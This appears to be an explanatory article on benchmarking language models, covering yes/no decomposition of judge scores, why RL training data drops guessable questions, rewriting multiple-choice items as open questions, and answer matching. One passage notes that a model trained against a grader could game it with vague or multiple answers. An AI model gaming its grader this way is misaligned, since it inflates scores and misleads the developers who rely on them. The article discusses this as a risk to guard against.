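According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, BinEval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with human ratings on SummEval, a set of graded summaries, the highest of the methods compared. BinEval came first on coherence, consistency and fluency, but an older method that asks GPT-4 for a single score did better on relevance. Relevance seems to require an overall judgment of whether a summary covers what matters in the article, which is hard to divide into separate checks.

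The number of questions matters too. An earlier method, UniEval, asks only one yes/no question for each quality, and its fluency scores had almost no correlation with people's when a weaker model did the grading. A single yes/no answer can't separate good writing from excellent writing, whereas eight answers allow nine different scores.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, uses a similar design with more safeguards. Clinicians gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and three grading models decide by majority vote whether a reply meets it. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so a model that scores 0.884 met criteria carrying 88.4% of the total weight. Each of the 25 models attempted all 718 tasks three times, and an empty reply scored zero.

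The tested model still writes a free answer in these methods, so they don't assume that a yes/no question tests the same ability. They rely on yes/no answers being easy to record and on the grader answering the small questions correctly. The judges that Chandak and colleagues tested too often accepted wrong answers, and a grader that did the same would inflate every score. Splitting the judgment into small questions makes this fault easier to find, since a researcher can look up which question wrongly got a yes.

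### Why training data leaves out guessable questions

Developers who train models on automatically graded questions have a stronger reason to avoid yes/no formats than benchmark builders do. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

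Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems and guesses on the rest. With free answers, almost every reward goes to a real solution. With four options, the model guesses another 20% of the problems correctly, so half the rewards go to lucky guesses. With yes/no questions, it guesses another 40% correctly, so lucky guesses get two thirds of the rewards. A benchmark builder can subtract the expected effect of guessing from the average score, but a trainer has to reward individual replies and can't tell which ones were lucky.

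For *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) therefore removed such questions from an initial collection of more than 640,000 mathematics problems. Their filters flagged 117,018 multiple-choice, 5,375 yes/no and 949 true/false questions. A program searched for patterns such as lettered options, and a language model looked for cases the patterns missed.

To avoid losing so many good problems, Albalak and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B rewrite multiple-choice questions as open ones. The model extracted the key facts, rewrote the question, and checked that nothing had changed and that the form of the answer was clear. This produced 88,983 questions. The researchers kept only those that at least one of two Llama models could solve, and dropped those that the smaller one always solved. After further filtering, 47,010 remained. Requiring a model to solve each question removes many questions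 with faulty answer keys, but it must also remove some sound ones that were too hard.

Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite multiple-choice finance questions as open questions. They sometimes made several open questions from one original, each built around a different option. Per-option conversion also makes several questions from one, but the *FEVO* questions require the model to produce an answer instead of accepting or rejecting one.

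To test whether rewriting helps, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on either the original multiple-choice questions or ReVeL's rewritten versions, and measured its average score on the four benchmarks.

| Training | Multiple-choice score | Score on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Rewritten questions | 46.8% | 34.0% |

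Training on multiple-choice questions raised the model's multiple-choice score but lowered its score on questions rewritten by ReVeL. Training on rewritten questions raised both scores. Part of the gain on rewritten questions may come from practice with ReVeL's formats, because ReVeL rewrote both the training and test questions. A smaller model's largest gain, from 5.7% to 18.6%, was on EMMA, where half the rewritten questions are true/false lists.

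### What closed questions still do better

A program can grade closed questions, in which the model picks from fixed replies, more consistently than any grading model can grade free answers. Once researchers have settled the readout and the answer key, the program will give the same reply the same mark every time. A commercial grading model can change or disappear. Using an open-weight matcher with fixed settings largely solves that problem, but everyone who wants to compare results then has to use the same matcher.

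A grading model can also be fooled. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once, and developers who train against the grader would have an incentive to try this. The researchers suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only under answer matching attracts suspicion.

The most serious limit of answer matching is that it needs questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions as unsuitable, with the largest losses in law, psychology and history. Liu and colleagues found that only 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU worked without options. A benchmark made only of the remaining questions would test a narrower range of subjects. Yes/no questions can cover some of the excluded ones, because a proposed answer can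 be clearly right or wrong even when nobody could list all the right answers.

Balepur and colleagues point out that models have to judge proposed answers when they grade other models or sort search results. A matcher only answers yes/no questions, so a yes/no benchmark is the natural way to test one.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) makes multiple-choice questions harder to guess without using a grading model. It puts the options of several questions into one pool, and the tested model has to assign a different option to each question. With *N* questions and *M* options, a random assignment is completely right with probability (*M* − *N*)!/*M*!. For five questions with four options each, that is about one in 1.9 million, compared with one in 1,024 when the questions are separate. The chance of guessing any one question falls from 25% to 5%.

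Pooling also makes eliminating weak options less useful, since the answers to the other questions may be plausible too. A model that recognises the right answer should score just as well, provided no other option in the pool also answers the question. The builder has to check for such options, which are more likely in larger pools.

### Reforming the questions

Balepur and colleagues want fewer multiple-choice tests but wouldn't abolish them. They estimate that people ask ChatGPT to evaluate or compare something in at most 7.2% of requests, whereas 71% of the tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. So they mainly propose dropping the answer options wherever a question allows it and grading short free answers.

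If a question keeps its multiple-choice options, the model could also be asked to explain its choice. A poor explanation would expose a gap in knowledge behind a right answer, and a good one could earn partial credit for a wrong answer. The same would work for yes/no questions, where a bare "yes" reveals little. But grading an explanation is harder than matching a short answer.

Balepur and colleagues also suggest ways to improve how researchers write and select questions. Language models could help apply educators' checklists for faults such as ambiguity or a second correct option. They also recommend item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. Two questions that only one model gets right have the same success rate, but the question is probably faulty if that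 model is the weakest and may just be hard if it is the strongest.

This method could be particularly useful after conversion. If the original question had an "all of the above" option, the converted answer key can wrongly list "no" for whether heat is a form of energy. The models that know the most about physics may then be marked wrong. Stronger models would score worse than weaker ones on that question, so a builder could find it without rereading thousands of others.

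Balepur and colleagues object to replacing closed questions altogether with realistic requests judged by humans or models, arguing that such tests are difficult to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Answer matching meets part of that objection, because comparing a response with a reference answer requires much less judgment from the grader. But it doesn't help with requests that have no reference answer, which include most of the writing, coding and explaining that people ask models to do.
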